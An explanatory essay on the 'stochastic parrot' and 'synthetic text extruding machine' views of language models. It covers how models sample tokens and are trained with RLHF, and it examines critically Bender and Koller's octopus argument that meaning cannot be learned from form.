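# The "Text Extrusion" View of Language Models: Critiques of It as a Basis for Claims About Understanding and Reasoning Text

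## How language models write, and what "text extrusion" claims

"Text extrusion" is a description of how large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text. It comes from Emily M. Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, who calls these systems "synthetic text extruding machines". An extruder is a factory machine that forces soft material, such as pasta dough or plastic, through an opening that gives it its shape. In Bender's comparison, the material is pieces of words, the shape comes from which pieces occur together in the training text, and no one inside the machine means anything by the output.

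People have used the description to argue about two questions. The first is whether a language model understands the text it produces. The second is whether a reader can take the working a model writes before its answer as an account of how the answer came about. This question became pressing only when developers began to train models to produce long stretches of such working. Neither question settles the other, since someone can understand a problem well and still give a false account of how they solved it, while a calculator can print its intermediate results accurately without understanding them.

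### Tokens and probabilities

Before text reaches the model, a program splits it into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list that usually has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. A common word such as "stove" is probably one token, while "extruding" may be split into two or three. Each token has a number, and the model, a large neural network, works with these numbers.

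The network assigns a probability to every token on the list, given the text so far. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) defines a language model by this task and traces the idea to Claude Shannon in 1949. Early language models only ranked candidate strings. For example, a speech recogniser would propose several transcriptions, and the language model would pick the most likely one. *ChatGP-why* (Bender, 2023) describes the later step from ranking strings to predicting the next word, which turns a language model into a text generator.

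Suppose the text so far is "She put the kettle on the", and suppose, to keep the numbers small, that the list has only three tokens. The network computes a score *s* for each. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities, with a setting *T* (the "temperature") that makes the outcome more or less predictable:

p(token) = e^(s/T) ÷ (the sum of e^(s/T) over all tokens)

| Next token | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
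|---|---|---|---|---|
| stove | 3 | 87.9% | 70.5% | 54.7% |
| table | 2 | 11.9% | 26.0% | 33.1% |
| moon | 0 | 0.2% | 3.5% | 12.2% |

The program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities. At T = 1, it picks a random number between 0 and 1 and chooses "stove" if the number is below 0.705, "table" if it is between 0.705 and 0.965, and "moon" if it is higher. If the number is 0.8, the program adds "table" to the text, and the network computes new probabilities for the token after "She put the kettle on the table". The program repeats this until it draws a token that means "stop". The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of the tokens drawn at each step.

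The scores depend on the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion of them. They start out random. In training, a program runs the network on a passage from the training data and computes a penalty, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually comes next. In the example, the penalty is 0.35 if the next token is "stove" and 3.35 if it is "moon". The program then shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the penalty, and repeats this over a very large body of text (570 gigabytes for GPT-3, according to Bender and colleagues).

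Some older language models were enormous tables of which words follow which. They counted n-grams, or runs of *n* words, and Bender and colleagues mention one with 1.8 trillion of them. But most long passages are new, so their count in such a table is zero. A neural network can still compute a probability for them. The training objective doesn't specify how, so different kinds of computation all count as next-token prediction. For example, the correct continuation of "347 × 28 =" is 9716. A network could predict it by storing that product or by doing something like multiplication, and it could get part of the way with a shortcut that yields only the last digit.

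### What developers add after training on text

After this stage, a model continues text. Given a question, it may well produce five more questions, as if continuing a worksheet. To turn it into an assistant, developers train it further on sample dialogues. In El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), Bender says that the companies have hired people to write dialogues and possible answers, and that this is partly why the output sounds so much like us.

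Developers next train the model on human preferences, using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers use many of these judgments to train a second network, the reward model, which gives every answer a score *r*. They fit it so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). If A scores 2 and B scores 1, that probability is about 73%. The developers then adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

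For some tasks, a program can judge the model's output by comparing the answer to a maths problem with a key or by running code against tests. Developers have the model produce, say, sixteen attempts at one problem. If four are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25. In one common method, each correct attempt then counts as 0.75 above average and each failed attempt as 0.25 below. The update makes all the tokens in the correct attempts more probable and all those in the failed ones less probable, in proportion to these differences. It treats the step that solved the problem the same as a useless remark next to it.

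The extrusion picture describes the mechanics less accurately after these later stages. The model still outputs probabilities over tokens, and the program still draws from them, but the probabilities no longer estimate what comes next in any collection of text. Training has shifted them towards whatever earned reward. Bender's remark about hired writers covers the sample dialogues, which are more human text. It covers reward less well, because the model then receives a number rather than text to imitate. "Shaped by which pieces of words occur together" is therefore a fair account of the first and largest stage, but an incomplete account of a current chatbot. Whether the missing part makes any difference to understanding is a separate question.

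### How reasoning text comes about

Most leading models now produce a stretch of text before the answer. The usual names are "chain of thought" and "reasoning trace"; "reasoning text" will do here, as a label for the stretch and without any view on whether reasoning goes on in it. (Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, count "chain of thought" among the terms that mislead by describing software in the vocabulary of cognition.)

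Mechanically it is ordinary output. A special token marks where the reasoning text begins and another marks where it ends. Between them the same loop runs, one token at a time, with the same kind of draw. Each token joins the text so far, so by the time the answer begins, the network's input consists of the user's question plus everything in the reasoning text. If *q* is the question, *r* a particular piece of reasoning text and *a* an answer, then

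P(a given q) = the sum, over every possible r, of P(r given q) × P(a given q and r)

The model first samples one reasoning text from a great many possible ones, then samples an answer based on that text. This helps partly because the network does a limited amount of computation for each token, so a longer text allows more computation. For the multiplication above, the reasoning text might contain 347 × 20 = 6940 and 347 × 8 = 2776, after which the model only has to add the two results.

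Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks made these texts long. In the simplest form of this training, the reward depends only on the final answer. Training therefore reinforces whatever wording tended to precede correct answers, and no part of the reward is for describing accurately what the network did. The reasoning text may still be an accurate account.

Users mostly don't see the reasoning text either. Developers of the best-known chatbots usually display a summary instead, although anyone can read the full text from some models with openly available parameters. Someone who reads "Checking the second case…" on a screen may therefore be reading only a summary of the reasoning text.

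### From parrots to extruders

Language models were compared to parrots before they were called text extrusion machines. *Philosophers On GPT-3 (updated with replies by GPT-3)*, by Zimmermann, Askell and colleagues, collected nine short philosophical reactions to GPT-3 in July 2020, soon after the model appeared. In it, Regina Rini expected people to stop checking whether they were dealing online with another human or with "an all-electronic statistical parrot", and she worried about what this would do to human conversation. She did not exactly think of the output as empty, and described GPT-3 as a statistical abstraction of what millions of minds had put in writing. Justin Khoo, in the same collection, used the parrot comparison for a purpose closer to Bender's. He wrote that bots speak only as parrots do, because they string words together with no aim of sharing a thought, and he concluded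 that free-speech principles do not protect their output. The computer scientist Stuart Russell also spoke of "randomized parrots" that year.

The phrase "stochastic parrot" followed in March 2021, in the title of the paper by Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. ("Stochastic" means randomly determined.) Most of the paper deals with the problems of ever larger models: their energy use, their expense, and training data that is too big for anyone to document and contains the prejudices of the internet. The phrase itself appears in a short passage on meaning. O'Toole (2022), who asked Bender about it, reports in *Phrase* that she coined it. He also quotes the sentence that defines it, which describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using probabilistic information about how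 they combine, "but without any reference to meaning".

The phrase soon spread beyond its authors. Language Log's *Stochastic popinjay and Perso-Arabic art / adab* reports that it became popular with people who wanted to play down ChatGPT, and that Bender observed others taking it as a slur against AI. In *Unsafe AI for Education*, Bender, Costello and colleagues (2025) devote an interview to its effects as a metaphor.

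Bender's phrase "synthetic text extruding machine" succeeded "stochastic parrot". She used it on *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, the podcast she hosts with the sociologist Alex Hanna, and in their book *The AI Con* (2025). The Spanish edition translates it as something like "machines that generate synthetic content", which loses the factory image. Bender and Hanna prefer this name to "AI", according to El País' *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026). The English phrase compares the software to a machine with no purposes of its own, whereas a parrot is alive and presumably has some, even if it doesn't understand the words it repeats. The change therefore suits Bender's wider campaign against talking about software as if it were a person.

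### The passage on meaning

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) claims that text from a language model is "not grounded in communicative intent", in a model of the world, or in a model of what the reader is thinking. Communicative intent is the effect a speaker wants to have on a listener by saying something, and grounding is a connection between words and something outside language. The paper's reason is that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener, and that the machine cannot do that.

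Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, reads these sentences sympathetically but finds some easier to defend than others. He sees an easy rebuttal to the reason given, which is that much of the training data *is* people sharing thoughts with a listener. He answers that the data contains only the surface of that exchange, not the intent. He has the most trouble with the denial of any model of the reader, because a whole industry now uses RLHF to tune the output to an imagined reader. He is more confident about the denial of any model of the world. A chatbot with live access to railway data can confirm that a train has left, but it receives the state of the train as text, like any other prompt, so he thinks little has changed at the level of meaning.

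That last step seems too quick, because a passenger who reads the departure board also learns about the train from text. If the passenger understands the board and the chatbot does not, the difference must lie in something else the passenger has, such as past experience with actual trains. Anyone who takes this view then has to defend the claim that this other thing matters for understanding.

The three denials also differ in how far experiments can test them. Researchers can at least partly test whether a network contains a model of the world by looking for one in its internal activity. Whether it has communicative intent depends a good deal on what an intent is. An experiment that found a world model would be evidence against one part of the sentence but not the others.

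### Four claims under one phrase

Someone who calls a chatbot a stochastic parrot or a text extruder may be making any of four claims: that it produces text by drawing likely tokens, that training on the form of language cannot give it meaning, that the reader supplies the coherence, or that nobody is accountable for what it produces. "Form" here means the observable part of language, the letters, sounds or bytes, apart from what people use them to convey.

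How models produce text is a matter of engineering, and the account of it is hardly disputed once it is amended to include reward. The claim about form and meaning is a separate philosophical thesis, which someone can reject while accepting everything about tokens. Bender and Alexander Koller published an argument for it in 2020, illustrated with an octopus that listens in on a telegraph cable.

The claim about readers is psychological. Bender told El País that when we know a language well, we seem to experience the meaning directly, without noticing the form. We work out by reflex what a writer must have wanted to convey with those words in that order, so we do it for synthetic text too. She told El Español that companies design their products to encourage this reflex, with first-person pronouns and the dots that suggest someone is typing. All this is plausible, and Bender and colleagues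 were right to warn in 2021 that the reflex can mislead researchers as well as everyone else. But readers of a letter also reconstruct what its writer meant, and nobody infers from this that the writer meant nothing. The reflex makes an impression of understanding poor evidence that a model understands, but it doesn't show that understanding is absent. Some outputs also succeed without a reader's interpretation, such as a program that passes its tests whether or not anyone looks at the code.

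Accountability for a text is a separate question from whether the system that produced it understands it. Salvaggio takes the phrase to mean fluent text "with no informed intention", produced by systems that operate without accountability, though he suspects that this is not quite what the authors claimed. Bender and Inie argue that language that treats the system as an agent hides the people who build and use it, and who ought to answer for its output. They could be right about this even if the system understood every word. Conversely, a printing press understands nothing, but a railway is still responsible for the timetables printed on it. Who is responsible for a text depends on the law and on what companies agree to answer for, so a legislature could change it without anyone changing the model.

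### Why the description needs a further premise

Bender makes part of this distinction herself. In a May 2026 post, *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*, she wrote that "stochastic parrot" is a description, not an argument or a hypothesis. Her argument about meaning is the one from 2020.

If "stochastic parrot" is a description rather than a hypothesis, a high test score can't refute it, though people often cite one as refuting "the stochastic parrot hypothesis". But then "it's only a stochastic parrot" also gives no reason to think that a model lacks understanding. Part of the description also goes beyond mechanics. Inspecting the sampling loop can confirm the part about probabilities, but not "without any reference to meaning". Those words state the conclusion of the 2020 argument and are only as secure as that argument.

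Without them, the claim is roughly that the model draws tokens from probabilities it acquired through training on text and, later, on rewards. This implies neither that the model understands nor that it doesn't. Similarly, "Her speech results from cells that fire when their inputs pass a threshold" is true of any speaker, but it leaves open whether she understands what she is talking about, because it describes the process at a level where the question doesn't arise.

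Several contributors to Zimmermann and colleagues' collection started from the same accurate description of how GPT-3 works but reached different conclusions. They disagreed, or were unsure, about what else one would have to know to judge its abilities. David Chalmers called GPT-3's training mindless, a mere analysis of the statistics of language, but added that doing it really well takes some of the capacities of general intelligence. He was undecided about whether GPT-3 understood, because it never connected its words to perception or action. Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, thought it hard to say whether the model understood language without a more precise account of understanding, and she asked whether it would have to be able to refer to the world. Henry Shevlin compared GPT-3, in the most abstract sense, to the predictive text on a phone, but found that it kept track of conversations.

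A description of the mechanism also doesn't settle whether reasoning text is a true account of how the model reached its answer. Reasoning text comes out of the same loop as all the model's other text, but that doesn't make the account true or false. Answering the question requires testing particular models to see how the text relates to the computation that produced the answer.

Concluding from this description that a language model does not understand requires another premise, and there are several candidates. One is that nothing without communicative intent can mean anything by its words. Another is that next-token prediction never picks up more than surface patterns, which is an empirical claim and could turn out false for one network and true for another. A third is that no system can learn meaning from form alone, however much form it gets and however well it predicts. Bender relies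 on the third premise, which is by far the strongest because, if it is true, no test score could count against it.

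## The argument that meaning cannot be learned from form

Google released a language model called BERT in 2018, and researchers soon began to write that BERT and models like it "understood" language. Bender (2024) recalls interminable arguments about this on Twitter, which led to a paper with Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) claim that a system trained only on form has "a priori no way to learn meaning". "A priori" means that the conclusion should follow from what form and meaning are, without testing a model.

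They make the argument in continuous prose. Split into premises, it goes like this:

1. A language model's training data consists only of form.
2. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language.
3. Form alone carries too little signal for a system to learn that relation.
4. To understand an expression is to recover the speaker's intent from it.

If the first three premises are true, a language model doesn't learn meaning. If the fourth is also true, it doesn't understand. Premise 1 describes how developers train a system, so it can be true of one model and false of another. Premises 2 and 4 are mostly definitions, and philosophers with other accounts of meaning reject them. Premise 3 needs the most defence, because it doesn't follow from premise 2. A doctor who already knows about infections can learn something about a patient's infection from a fever chart, even though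 the chart contains no bacteria.

### Meaning as a relation

Bender and Koller write meaning as

M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions in a language and I is the set of communicative intents. E × I contains every possible pairing of the two, while M contains only the pairs in which a speaker can use the expression to convey the intent. For example, M contains "It's cold in here" paired with the intent of getting a listener to close the window, and the same sentence paired with the intent of explaining why the bread hasn't risen. It doesn't contain the sentence paired with the intent of asking the time, unless the speaker and listener have agreed on a code.

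The second relation leaves out the particular occasion:

C ⊆ E × S

S is the set of standing meanings, which are what expressions contribute in every context of use. The standing meaning of "It's cold in here" is roughly that the temperature is low where the speaker is. C pairs forms with standing meanings, and every language has its own C, so the form "gift" is paired with a present in English and with poison in German. Bender and Koller don't choose between theories of what standing meanings are, but they require standing meanings to have an interpretation, such as a way of checking a sentence against a model of the world (a thermometer would be enough for "It's cold in here").

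In conversation, the speaker picks an expression whose standing meaning suits their intent. The listener identifies that standing meaning, then uses what she knows about the speaker and the situation to guess the intent. In an example Bender and Koller borrow from the psychologist Herbert Clark, a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", and the listener has to work out that this means putting a hand inside the flap of a coat.

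Bender and Koller allow intents to be about abstract worlds outside language, such as bank accounts and computer file systems, as well as the physical world. A system therefore wouldn't need eyes or hands to have access to some of the things people talk about.

They hold that form carries too little signal for learning either relation. The claim about C seems to me bolder. Learning M involves guessing what particular people wanted on particular occasions, and much of that never gets written down. But a standing meaning stays the same across millions of uses, and I would expect a statistical learner to pick up that kind of regularity, at least in part.

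### The octopus

The best-known thought experiment in "Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) is about a hyper-intelligent octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. The octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at detecting statistical patterns, and in time it learns to predict B's replies very accurately. Then it gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

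At first A makes small talk. Bender and Koller accept that the octopus might handle such talk, because messages about a pretty sunset mainly serve to keep someone company, and the replies only have to be coherent.

Next, A invents a coconut catapult, sends B detailed building instructions and asks for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, so it couldn't build the catapult even if it were able to build things underwater. It may notice that B used to answer similar messages, about mangoes and nails, with "Cool idea, great job!", and send the same reply. A may well be satisfied, but only because she makes sense of the reply herself.

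Finally, a bear attacks A. She has a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. According to Bender and Koller, the octopus has no idea what she means, and A would discover the deception if she survived long enough.

The story is meant to support premise 3, that form carries too little signal. It also illustrates premise 4, since A keeps looking for an intent behind the replies when there is none of the kind she imagines. It resembles John Searle's Chinese Room (1980), in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following a rule book. But Searle assumes that the man's answers are as good as a Chinese speaker's, and argues that the man still understands nothing. Bender and Koller argue that a system trained only on form would not do as well as a speaker, and that a sufficiently sensitive test would reveal the difference.

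When the paper came out, readers objected to details of the story. *To Dissect an Octopus* (Michael, 2020), a long analysis of the debate, lists several objections, including that B might never have heard of bears and that people also give vague and unhelpful answers. Bender replied, in a conference chat that Michael quotes, that the thought experiment was supposed to show what is missing from the octopus's input, and that whether the octopus could fool A wasn't really the point.

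This reply protects the story from such objections, but it also limits what the story can prove. Michael calls the scenarios illustrative rather than diagnostic. When Bender and Koller write that the octopus doesn't know what "coconut" refers to, they stipulate what someone who doubts premise 3 would question. By their own account, answering in the bear scenario takes reasoning and creative thinking as well as a link between words and things, so an octopus that failed might lack any of these.

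### Java, photographs and a Thai library

Bender and Koller offer two narrower cases to separate the link from the reasoning. In one, a language model is trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, with no compiler and no record of what any program does when it runs. The model is then asked to run a program and give the output. Bender and Koller take a program's meaning to be the function from its inputs to its outputs. For a program that doubles a number, that function turns 4 into 8. Using code this way removes most of the ambiguity of ordinary speech and the need to guess at a speaker's state of mind.

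In the other case, the model trains on English text and, separately, on a very large collection of unlabeled photographs. It then gets a photograph and a question such as "How many dogs in the picture are jumping?" Bender and Koller call both tests ridiculous and say that this is the point. They argue that a system that had learned the meaning of Java or English could pass them, but that these systems have never received the information they would need.

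Both cases support premise 3. The photograph case is more interesting because the model has access to something outside language and lacks only the connection between the two. But it isn't obvious that the model couldn't learn this connection. Dogs appear near grass, leads and people in photographs, and the word "dog" appears near "grass", "lead" and "walk" in text, so a learner might be able to match the two patterns. Experiments can test whether this works, and researchers have since run some that resemble both cases.

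Bender later added a thought experiment about a language the reader doesn't know. She had explained this choice in a podcast interview, Gradient Dissent's *Emily M. Bender — Language Models and Linguistics*. She said that a language model receives words only as sequences of characters, and that this is easier to imagine with a language you don't speak.

In the version that Bender presented in September 2023, you are in the National Library of Thailand with unlimited time but nobody to talk to. Someone has removed every document that contains a picture or any writing that isn't Thai. Bender asks whether you could learn Thai. People suggest looking for an illustrated encyclopaedia, but those have been removed. You could look for short sequences that keep recurring and infer that they are grammatical words, or look for a book that is obviously a translation of one you know well. Bender concludes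 that only strategies that bring in outside information work.

This is another argument for premise 3, and it is fairly persuasive, but the translated book complicates it. Suppose you recognise the Bible by its numbered chapters and verses and use it to work out thousands of Thai words, although nobody has shown you a Thai word next to the thing it names. You did this by combining the patterns in the text with your general knowledge of the Bible and the world. Bender is right that this knowledge came from outside the library, and a network with random parameters starts without it. But the example still suggests that patterns can help you learn meaning when they are combined with something else, and it leaves open how much else is needed.

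Bender and Koller also appeal to research on children. Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it. English-learning babies picked up the sounds of Mandarin from brief play with a Mandarin speaker, but not from Mandarin television or radio. Toddlers learned a new word from an adult who was attending to the same object, though not from an adult speaking behind a screen. This is good evidence that young children need interaction. It is weaker evidence for premise 3, because television shows pictures along with speech, so the children failed to learn from material that went beyond form and linked words to things. They may have failed because of how children learn rather than what the material contained.

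### The replies Bender and Koller gave in advance

Their paper answers several objections that colleagues had raised. One was that there is so much text in the world that it must be enough to learn meaning from. They reply that the quantity is irrelevant, because the octopus would not learn meaning however long it listened.

That is correct if text contains no information about the relation. If it contains a little, the amount of text matters a great deal. For example, if a coin lands heads 51% of the time, you would expect one more head in 100 tosses than from a fair coin. Chance alone typically moves the count by about five, so you would learn almost nothing about the bias. In 100,000 tosses you would expect 1,000 extra heads, while chance typically moves the count by only about 160, so the bias would be unmistakable. Bender and Koller write that the signal is "not sufficient", but their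 reply about quantity depends on the stronger claim that the signal is zero or stops growing before it becomes sufficient.

Another objection is that with enough text the octopus could keep up the conversation without learning meaning. Bender and Koller answer that people constantly form new intents about a changing world, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But a general rule can also produce replies, including ones that were never memorised. A child who knows the hundred one-digit sums and how to carry can add any of the million pairs of numbers between 0 and 999, as well as longer numbers she has never seen. Bender and Koller's answer shows that a finite list of replies isn't enough, but to rule out learning from form, they would also need to show that no general rule learned from form is enough.

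The most troublesome objection concerns Java. Code on GitHub contains many unit tests, short pieces of code that specify what a program should return for a given input. For example, `assertEquals(double(4), 8)` checks that doubling 4 gives 8. Bender and Koller accept that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from unit tests, but only if its developer had equipped it to identify and interpret them, in which case it would have partial grounding in addition to form. They give a similar answer about datasets in which people have marked one sentence as following from another. They say that either the labels go beyond form, or the system learns to find instances of the relation without understanding the sentences.

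Michael doesn't think the developer has to do anything special. When a model that predicts the next token reaches `assertEquals(double(4),`, the correct output usually comes next. Predicting it well requires working out what the program does, so every unit test in the training data gives the model practice at running Java. He also points to less obvious clues. For example, the numbers programmers use to pick items from a list nearly always fall within its length when the program runs, which provides some evidence of how Java does arithmetic. He cautions that programmers choose which cases to test, so a learner might confuse their habits with the rules of the language.

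The exchange shows that "form" can mean two things in this argument. If it means strings of characters, GitHub is only form, but it still contains information about what programs do, so premise 3 looks doubtful for Java. If it means strings that contain no information about anything outside them, premise 3 is true almost by definition, but premise 1 is false of GitHub and probably of the web, where people also post tide tables, chess games and questions with their answers. The argument needs a single sense of "form" that makes both premises true.

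Bender and Koller still have a good answer for English. A unit test links a program to an output that is itself a string, and since the meaning of a program is a function from inputs to outputs, that may be all there is to learn. But English words also refer to things that aren't strings, such as coconuts, which text can describe but not contain.

### Systems trained on more than form

Bender and Koller define a language model as any system trained only to predict strings. Premise 1 is therefore true of everything they call a language model, and its relevance depends on which products fit that definition. Bender (2025) restated the argument, writing that models such as GPT-3 train on string prediction and that "their only input is form". This is a fair description of GPT-3 in 2020, apart from the complication about unit tests. It doesn't describe most current chatbots, because developers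 further train them with human ratings and rewards for working code, and many also train on images.

The paper exempts systems of this kind, stating that its arguments don't apply to a system that also trains on reading comprehension data. It describes adding photographs, or records of conversations that include signs that communication succeeded, such as where the listener looked, as an exciting avenue. If form comes with grounding data, the paper says, meaning can conceivably be learned "to the extent that the communicative intent is represented in that data", so the additions have to be judged by what they contain.

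Human ratings reflect how a reader received an answer, which makes them a crude version of the success signals that Bender and Koller mention. Raters often prefer an answer because it is closer to what the request was for, so ratings carry some information about M, the relation between expressions and intents. But each rating is a single number that also reflects tone, length and the rater's own mistakes. Ratings contain very little information about which object a word refers to.

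The model in the Java thought experiment is trained on code alone, with no information about what the code does when it runs. Code execution can supply that information. When developers reward a model for code that passes tests, its training depends on what programs do. Many systems also receive the output of their programs while they work, and can try again. This output can provide grounding even though it is text, because input seems to count as grounding when it depends on the state of the thing in question, and a program's output depends on what the program did. Bender and Koller already accept photographs as grounding, although a photograph reaches a network as a list of numbers.

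Captions supply the connection between words and images that was missing in the photograph case. A system trained on captioned photographs can at least try to count the jumping dogs. Captions work best for things a camera can show, and help less with words like "mortgage" or "yesterday".

After these exemptions, the argument still applies to a model trained only to predict text, including most chatbots after the first stage of training, before they are trained with rewards. Someone who thinks such a model has acquired meaning still has to answer premise 3. But the argument doesn't establish that a current chatbot understands nothing, because it isn't about that kind of system. Bender and Koller also accept that a learner can pick up more facets of meaning as it gets more kinds of information. On that view, the question about a chatbot trained with images and code execution is how much it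 has learned and about what, and the 2020 argument gives no way to answer it.

A defender could reply that the additions are tiny compared with the text, so a chatbot is still *nearly* a pure language model. The strength of this reply depends on how much grounding a learner needs once it has learned the patterns in the text.

### How much is missing

Michael's main objection is that the amount may be small. He starts from the familiar fact that people often use statistics to learn about things they never observe. Suppose someone rolls a die out of your sight and calls out the numbers. Now and then they swap the fair die for a loaded one that lands on six half the time, and later they swap it back. Statisticians call the model behind this a hidden Markov model. With a long enough list of numbers, you can work out that there are two dice, what the odds are for each, and roughly when the swaps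 happened, but not that the loaded die is the red one.

To match the odds to the colours, you need the answer to one yes-or-no question, or one bit of information. With ten dice, each with different odds and a different colour, there are about 3.6 million possible matchings, so you would need about 22 bits. That is still very little compared with what you had already worked out from the list. Michael suggests measuring what a language model has learned about meaning in the same way, by how much more information it would need. He notes that the comparison favours the learner, because you were allowed to assume from the start that hidden dice produced the numbers.

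He then applies the idea to colour words. In his example, the octopus has worked out from the messages where every colour word lies on scales from light to dark, warm to cool, and saturated to washed out, but it doesn't know what "light" or "warm" mean. It follows the cable to the shore and asks A to show it examples from both ends of each scale. After these few demonstrations it can pick out lavender things, though nobody has shown it any. Michael finds it hard to accept any account of when it learned what "lavender" means except "partly underwater, and partly on land".

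One could say instead that the octopus learned about meaning only once it reached the beach. Michael replies that the messages contain the same information whether the octopus reads them before or after seeing A's examples, and that the order shouldn't matter to a perfect reasoner. If the octopus had seen the examples first, we would happily say that it learned the word "lavender" from the messages, much as people learn words from novels.

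I think this is right about the information, though Bender and Koller could still refuse to call the underwater part meaning. They come close to refusing when they write that a language model may capture something that helps a later system learn meaning "without being meaning itself". Bender made a larger concession in the conference chat, where she wrote that the patterns of language contain a lot of information, and that once you have a "toe hold" somewhere you can in principle combine it with those patterns and get a long way. She added that she wasn't claiming this was easy, or that such systems existed.

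With this concession, premise 3 supports only the claim that there is some part of meaning a system can't learn from form, not that it can't learn any. The missing part might be large or small. Michael also points out that every learner starts with some bias about what patterns to expect, such as assuming that texts tell events in order. A bias like this could be part of the toehold, so even the octopus in the story might have been born with some of it.

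He also sees a weakness in the claim about tests. Bender and Koller say that *some* test would expose the octopus, without saying which, so a system could pass a thousand tests without refuting the claim. They handle one possible counterexample similarly. Some systems learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, without any example translations. Bender and Koller write that if these became as accurate as ordinary translation systems, that would seem to contradict their conclusion, but they would then infer that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. This is consistent, but it means that bad translations wouldn't have been much evidence for their thesis, since good ones wouldn't have counted against it.

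Michael accepts parts of the argument. He thinks it is right to ask how a system produces its answers, and to distrust tests that a system could pass by recalling something similar. He also notes that next-word prediction doesn't inherently favor true statements over common ones, so anyone who wants a truthful system has to specify that goal separately.

### The octopus as a scientist

In *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, Guerzhoy (2024) compares a hyper-intelligent octopus to early astronomers, who saw points of light move across the sky and didn't know why. They tried many theories, a lot of them wrong, and eventually arrived at a good one. The octopus could likewise consider possible theories of what lies above the water and choose the simplest one that accounts for the messages. This is Occam's razor, the principle that the simpler of two theories is preferable if all else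 is equal.

The simplest theory of the messages may well be a model of the islands. Suppose the messages often mention the time of high tide, and that A and B independently give times that are about fifty minutes later each day. The octopus could store each message as a separate fact, or it could suppose that A and B are both observing something that follows a regular cycle. The second theory is much shorter and also predicts future messages. The same reasoning could apply to daylight, hunger, or falling coconuts.

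Guerzhoy admits that a real octopus would feel the tides, which he calls "cheating", so he asks his students whether a mathematical constant could play the same role. An octopus that had studied circles would recognise 3.14159 in any message and could start to guess at the words around it. Bender would presumably count this as outside information too, like the familiar book in the Thai library, though it would be a very small amount.

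The comparison with astronomers has limits. Guerzhoy points out that the octopus, unlike the astronomers, can't influence which observations it gets, at least until it starts sending messages. Michael worries that an octopus that only listens may learn what goes with what without learning what causes what, and may then go wrong when something unusual happens, such as a bear attack. But astronomers learned a good deal about what makes planets move without ever moving one. A more serious difficulty is that a simpler theory can make less accurate predictions. Guerzhoy mentions that the first models of Copernicus predicted the sky less well than the best models that put the earth at the centre. A learner judged only on its next prediction might have kept the wrong theory, and we need evidence about actual networks to know which sort of theory they settle on.

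Bender and Koller made one concrete prediction, about arithmetic. In an appendix they gave GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, the words "Three plus five equals" and got no correct answer in five attempts. They treated arithmetic as a world outside language and wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM". Guerzhoy counts this as a failed prediction and cites Lee and colleagues (2023), who taught small networks of the same general type to add whole numbers. He thinks Bender and Koller overlooked the possibility that a learner's built-in biases could lead it to a model that matches the world. The failure matters because arithmetic was their own example of something that form couldn't provide. Still, people can add by following rules for writing digits, so arithmetic is probably among the easiest parts of the outside world to recover from text. Success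 at it is therefore weaker evidence that a model could learn about physical objects such as coconuts.

Guerzhoy concludes only that the octopus could in principle learn what is going on above the water, or that if it couldn't, nobody has given a clear reason why. If he is right, the bear scenario could end differently, because an octopus with a good model of the islands, in which sharp sticks hurt animals and fire scares them, could give A useful advice. Its model would also include something hard and round that grows on trees and flies well from a catapult, which it would call a "coconut". If it were shown a coconut and a mango, it might not know which was which until it tried throwing them. Whether it understood the word before then depends on what one thinks meaning requires.

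## What meaning requires: intent, reference or role

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language (premise 2), and understanding an expression as recovering the speaker's intent (premise 4). Philosophers have long disagreed about such definitions. Some think that a speaker's words mean something because of what she intends by them. Others think that meaning depends on where the words came from, or on how they connect with her other words and concepts.

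Any definition of meaning has to allow for people who know about a thing only at second hand. A woman blind from birth may say that her front door is red. A student who has read a single sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano may repeat it to a friend. A child may say that 91 isn't a prime number, although nobody has ever seen or touched a prime number. All three mean something by what they say, and a definition that includes them may also include a language model.

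### Meaning as intent

The account closest to Bender and Koller's comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who set it out in 1957. On his analysis, a speaker means something by an utterance if she intends

1. to produce some effect in a listener, such as getting him to believe something,
2. the listener to recognise that she intends this, and
3. his recognition to be part of what brings the effect about.

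The third condition does most of the work. In one of Grice's examples, you show a man a photograph of someone being too familiar with his wife. The photograph will convince him whatever he thinks you are up to. If you draw the same scene, the drawing tells him something only if he realises that you are trying to tell him something. On Grice's account, you meant something by the drawing but not by the photograph. (He also set this kind of meaning apart from natural meaning, as when smoke means fire.)

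The blind woman, the student and the child all easily meet Grice's conditions. But the student has to intend to say something about *Peano*, and Grice's conditions don't explain how a thought gets to be about one man rather than another. The intent account therefore requires an account of reference.

Grice's conditions are about speakers, so applying them to a language model means asking whether it intends anything by its output, whereas premise 4 is about listeners. A system could be good at working out what other people want without wanting anything itself. It might, for example, sort complaint letters into requests for a refund and requests for an apology. Showing that a model has no intentions would therefore not show that it can't recover anyone else's.

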